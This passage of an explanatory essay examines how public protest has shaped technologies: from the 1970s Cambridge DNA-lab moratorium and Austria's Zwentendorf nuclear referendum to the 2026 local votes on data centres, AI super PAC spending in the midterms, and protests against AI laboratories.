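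Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, supported them. After two crowded hearings that summer, the city council called for a three-month pause on P3 and P4 work and later extended the pause. The universities complied.

The city then appointed a review board of eight residents, including a nurse, a physician, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. They spent more than 100 hours on the subject and heard scientists argue on both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines plus some local conditions, such as a city biohazards committee. The council enacted these recommendations in February. The law banned P4 work and covered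 every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it.

The protest therefore delayed the research by about seven months and tightened the rules, but it did not stop the technology. Biotechnology companies began moving to Cambridge a few years later, and the city became one of the industry's main centres. Clear local rules may have helped to attract them, although Harvard and MIT would have been a strong draw anyway. In 1978, however, a Harvard team that needed a P4 laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene took the experiment to a British government site at Porton Down.

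The opponents had several advantages. The laboratory needed a building in a city whose council was willing to intervene, experts disagreed in public, and the council acted before construction. Their uninvited pressure also led to an invited process, which had unusual influence because the council was waiting for the board's answer.

### Austria's vote on Zwentendorf

Austrians rejected nuclear power only after the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was ready to open. The government had begun a series of public debates in 1976 to reassure people about the plant, but the debates gave its opponents a platform. As protests grew and the main parties disagreed, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put the question to a binding referendum.

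On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters in an Austrian referendum opposed opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. The margin was about 29,500 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the following month, and Zwentendorf never generated nuclear electricity.

Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost the vote, which gave some of his opponents a reason to vote no besides nuclear power. The margin was so small that they could easily have decided the result. Kreisky stayed in office, and his party won a larger majority in 1979.

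Zwentendorf is a partial exception to Collingridge's rule that a technology becomes hard to control once it is entrenched. Austria could still refuse nuclear power because it had built only one plant and did not yet depend on it. But the refusal was expensive, because Austria had paid for a plant it would not use and built a coal-fired one nearby to replace it.

### Why similar protests had different results

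In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the German political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany to explain why comparable movements achieved more in some countries than in others. He attributed the differences to two features of the countries' political systems. One was openness, meaning how easily new demands could enter politics through parties, legislatures and interest groups. The other was the state's capacity to carry out its chosen policies, which is lower where courts, regional governments or private companies can obstruct them.

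| Country | Openness to new demands | Capacity to carry out policy | Protesters' main tactics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | High | High | Lobbying, party politics and a referendum | Parliament adopted a plan to phase out nuclear power |
| United States | High | Low | Lawsuits, licensing hearings and state ballots | Delays, stricter rules and higher costs |
| France | Low | High | Demonstrations and site occupations | The programme went ahead almost unchanged |
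| West Germany | Low | Low | Demonstrations, site occupations and lawsuits | Courts and regional politicians delayed or stopped some plants |

Two protests against nuclear reactors in the 1970s had different outcomes. In February 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in West Germany. A court soon suspended construction, and the reactor was never built. In July 1977 tens of thousands marched against the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville, in France. A police grenade killed one marcher, and the state finished the reactor. The French protest was at least as large, but French opponents had no comparable court or regional government to turn to.

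Kitschelt also distinguished between protests that win a new right to be heard, those that change the policy itself, and those that lastingly change the political system. West German protesters won few new rights at first, but they helped to found the Green party, which joined the national government in 1998 and negotiated Germany's first nuclear phase-out. Policy victories can be reversed, as in Sweden, which planned to close its reactors by 2010 but still runs some of them and wants to build more.

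The theory is persuasive, but the evidence for it is limited. Kitschelt compared four countries, each with a different combination of features, so any other difference between them could also explain the results. France, for example, had little coal or oil of its own and a single state-owned electricity company. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. Protesters' lawsuits added to the costs, but they were not the only reason the industry stopped growing.

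Famous cases also give a biased picture, because few people write about a petition that a council ignored. If 50 of 1,000 protests succeeded, and historians studied 15 of the successes and 5 of the failures, their readers would see a success rate of 75% when the true rate was 5%. Cambridge and Zwentendorf therefore show that public pressure can work, but not how often it does. Kitschelt reduced this bias by including France, where the protesters mostly lost.

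### The data-centre votes of November 2026

The local ballot measures of 3 November 2026 are better evidence in this respect, because there is a complete list of them. Voters chose the more restrictive option in 40 of the 41. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted them by type:

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centres completely | 5 | Approved |
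| Ban some data centres, such as large ones | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Apply zoning rules to land that had none | 2 | Approved |
| Require voters' approval for certain projects | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Rejected |
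| Rezone land, permit a data centre or uphold terms for negotiating one | 6 | Rejected |
| Require a review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so a council could legally ignore them. The votes were also concentrated in a few places. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four of Ohio's were about different pieces of land in one city, Wilmington. Bonatesta reports that voters had also favoured limits in all six measures earlier in 2026. Three more were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

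Voters were not simply agreeing with whatever the question proposed, because they approved measures against data centres and rejected measures in favour of them.

Selection bias is a bigger concern, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where somebody has organised. Whalen (2026) reports in *Voters across the country reject data centers* that a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped many communities draft their measures. Towns that welcome data centres have little reason to hold a vote, so 40 out of 41 overstates how uniform opinion is across the country.

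Polls nevertheless suggest that opposition to data centres is widespread. Trapnell cites an October survey in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building them, and Whalen cites a national one in which only 11% of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their own community.

The campaigners had solved much of the problem Mancur Olson described, in which each household has too little at stake to organise. A data centre's neighbours live near each other and expect the same noise, traffic and bills. One group of lawyers can supply the same draft measure to many towns, and each voter then only has to mark a ballot paper.

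### The AI industry's election money

The industry also tried to influence who would write the laws, mainly through super PACs. These American campaign committees can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

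Two rival networks dominated this spending, and both had money from AI companies' leaders:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million), among others |
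| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

Their biggest fight was the June primary to choose the Democratic candidate for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future targeted Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI models, and he came second to Micah Lasher. But Stan notes that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Bores's side also spent nearly twice as much as his opponents did, so the result isn't a simple victory for money.

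A legislator in another state who saw $8 million go towards defeating Bores might still decide not to sponsor an AI bill. But the spending also gave the subject a great deal of publicity. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). Nobody has yet measured which effect was larger.

Leading the Future's largest competitive contest in the general election was the South Carolina Senate race. The Republican candidate, Darline Graham, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the AI money behind Graham range from nearly $4.1 million, in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), to $4.8 million, in Stan's report. Before the final weeks, Graham had already received over three times as much from pro-AI groups as any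 other candidate, according to Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026).

Otherwise the network mostly avoided close races. Stan reports that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly on safe seats. By Sledge's count, published five days before the vote, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

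### What the election results prove

The morning after the 2026 midterms, the results looked like a public revolt against AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that anger over data centres had helped Democrats to win. Stan reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First was not a neutral judge, since it had spent millions opposing the industry's side and had lost its own biggest contest.

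The national swing to the Democrats is a strong alternative explanation for the industry's losses. Bonatesta reports that by 5 November the party had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and Republicans had made no net gains in any chamber. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to Rouhandeh. Anyone who backed more Republicans than Democrats that year was likely to lose many of the close races, whatever voters thought of AI.

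South Carolina looks like the best counterexample, because Republicans usually win there easily, but Democrats might have won it without mentioning data centres. White lists other surprising Democratic victories that night, including Senate seats in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where the outside technology money White lists came from the cryptocurrency industry.

Ohio's Senate race is also easy to misread. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, made data centres a central issue and called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", according to Trapnell. He won despite $64 million spent to defeat him, but White reports that the money came from cryptocurrency companies, not AI companies. White also finds that the two industries' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, but this count combines both industries, so it is weak evidence about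 AI alone.

Voters' own explanations only partly show whether data centres changed their votes, because people who had already chosen a party for other reasons could still have told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor. Before the election, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found only limited evidence that candidates' positions on data centres consistently decide who wins.

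The industry's high success rate depends heavily on which races its super PACs enter. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI super PACs copied, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

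Supporting a candidate who is sure to win can still be worthwhile if the aim is to influence the candidate rather than the election. A member of Congress in a safe seat doesn't need the money to win, but may remember who gave it and worry about who would receive it next time. The safe-seat spending therefore looks more like lobbying than campaigning. The November results cannot show whether it worked. Those members' votes on AI bills in the next Congress would be better evidence.

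OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". He also mentioned job losses and the feeling that nobody had asked for AI systems that people can't avoid.

The local ballot measures are stronger evidence of what voters wanted than the congressional races, because each measure covered one subject and no candidate's party affected the choice. The results show that voters did not want data centres on the terms offered, but not that they wanted AI companies to stop developing more powerful models. A data centre would cause most of the local problems people complained about even if it were not used for AI.

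Developers argue that communities are giving up jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. This is a fair point about some projects, since the taxes can pay for schools and the power and water problems may be solvable. President Trump called the opposition a "China PR thing", but experts told PolitiFact that this was exaggerated, according to a headline listed by Data Center Watch. Foreign propaganda also seems unlikely to explain why voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected a rezoning plan.

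### How many projects local opposition has stopped

Several organisations count the projects that local opposition has disrupted, and they get very different totals for 2026:

| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
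| Relae | July to September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Cancelled | Not stated | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap | The year to early October | Cancelled | Not stated | At least $260 billion |

The first two rows come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted seven stopped projects in the first quarter of 2025. Of the 16 projects stopped in the first quarter of 2026, local governments formally denied seven and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

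Some of the variation comes from definitions, since a delayed project may still go ahead. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), so its total is probably too low. But a developer may look at several sites for one data centre, and counting each rejected site would overstate the loss. The organisations also sell data or advice about these risks, which gives them a reason to emphasise the problem.

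Heatmap's figures show that local opposition often succeeds. Developers cancelled about half of the projects that faced local backlash in 2026. This figure is more informative than a list of famous victories because it includes the failures. But it probably leaves out protests too weak to attract notice, and some of the cancelled projects might have failed anyway for lack of power, customers or money.

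Kitschelt's theory fits this pattern well. A developer needs land, zoning approval, water and a grid connection, and several bodies can refuse or delay these. Opponents who lose at the planning board can try the council, the courts or the ballot. The United States offered anti-nuclear campaigners similar opportunities, and they too were better at obstructing individual plants than at changing national policy.

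### Whether refusals slow AI or move it elsewhere

The cancellations are large but a small part of what companies plan to build. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American data-centre projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap's $260 billion would be roughly 9% of that, though the two sources may not cover the same projects.

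The $260 billion is not directly comparable with the more than $800 billion that Heatmap says the largest technology companies expected to spend in 2026. A large data centre takes several years to build and equip, so cancelling a $10 billion project removes only part of that sum from any one year's spending. The company may also spend the money at another site.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what a lasting loss could do. Suppose that AI companies' total computing power would otherwise double every year, and that local refusals prevent a tenth of each year's growth. Computing power would then multiply by 1.9 a year instead of 2:

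After one year: 1.9 instead of 2, or about one month behind

After five years: 1.9⁵ = 24.8 instead of 2⁵ = 32, or about five months behind

The delay would be shorter if companies rebuilt elsewhere or used their existing chips more efficiently, and longer if more places refused. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how much the cancellations have affected AI development. They do suggest that local opposition would have to grow a great deal to slow AI by years.

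Refusals appear to push projects elsewhere, or at least officials expect them to. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, paused development for six months after developers approached nearby communities, although it had received no proposal itself. Data Center Watch describes these and other cases as a new phase in which communities act before a project arrives.

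If one town refuses a data centre and the next one accepts it, the refusal changes who lives beside it but not how much AI companies build. The second town may be poorer or less organised. Mahoney reports that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour. She traces much of the national opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, who challenged pollution and the lack of public oversight at Elon Musk's xAI facility. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines there. The company also installed turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second Memphis data centre. That choice shows how easily a company can put part of a project outside local officials' jurisdiction, though the protests may not have caused it.

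A developer can avoid a county's moratorium by moving a few miles, but avoiding a statewide one may mean finding a different grid, workforce and supply of land. Data Center Watch counted proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states in early 2026, and a ban in Maine failed by one vote in the state House. New York's governor later launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit, according to Data Center Watch. The Texas case is particularly important because the state's Republican government has generally welcomed large industrial projects.

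Companies could also build abroad. That would end American neighbours' complaints about noise and bills, but it would not reduce the risks from the models, and American regulators might find the data centres harder to inspect. A refusal that sends a project to a country with weaker oversight could therefore increase those risks.

### How refusals change the terms

Local opposition has had a clearer effect on the conditions that developers face. Data Center Watch reports that states have considered or adopted rules on who pays for new power lines and other grid costs, and that some have restricted the non-disclosure agreements that companies ask local officials to sign. These measures respond to complaints about bills and secrecy.

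Some of the November measures set terms instead of banning construction. In Perry, Ohio, developers of hyperscale data centres who want certain tax incentives must now give the community financial guarantees. In Grove City, Ohio, a development now needs voters' approval if it would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or use over 500,000 gallons of water daily, according to Bonatesta. A developer could respond by designing a smaller project or offering residents a better deal.

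Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, objected to the amount of water that a planned Google data centre would use for cooling. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit, and Google said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design. The opponents had changed the part of the technology that concerned them, but air cooling generally needs more electricity, which can add to problems in other communities.

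A pause can be useful, as it was in Cambridge, if officials use it to write better rules. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium while it prepares land-use regulations and environmental standards. But a pause can also expire before any new rules replace it. The three moratoriums that voters approved in Maine last only six months, and developers with enough money can wait that long.

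None of these conditions controls what an AI company's models can do, which is why some campaigners target the companies directly.

### Protests against AI itself

The largest early appeal was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in March 2023. It asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including prominent AI researchers. None of the leading companies adopted the pause, but the letter brought the subject into the news while governments were deciding what to do about AI.

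Groups such as PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, have held demonstrations outside AI companies' offices. In June 2025 PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind in London, arguing that Google had broken a promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of the model's safety testing. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. Google did not accept that it had broken its commitment.

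In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi wanted the head of DeepMind to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if the other companies did too. Both men ended their strikes without getting what they asked for. Such protests can attract attention, but a company can continue training models during them.

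Workers have achieved more concrete results, because companies need their labour. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, with AI as one of several issues, and the studios lost money every week until they agreed to a contract. Under the contract, AI cannot receive credit as a writer, and a studio cannot force writers to use it. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees, and the contract did not settle whether studios could train AI systems on writers' scripts. The strike set terms for one industry's use of AI rather than trying to stop the technology.

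Staff at AI companies have similar power, but their victories can be temporary. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, which it could do because no law or contract required it to keep the pledge.
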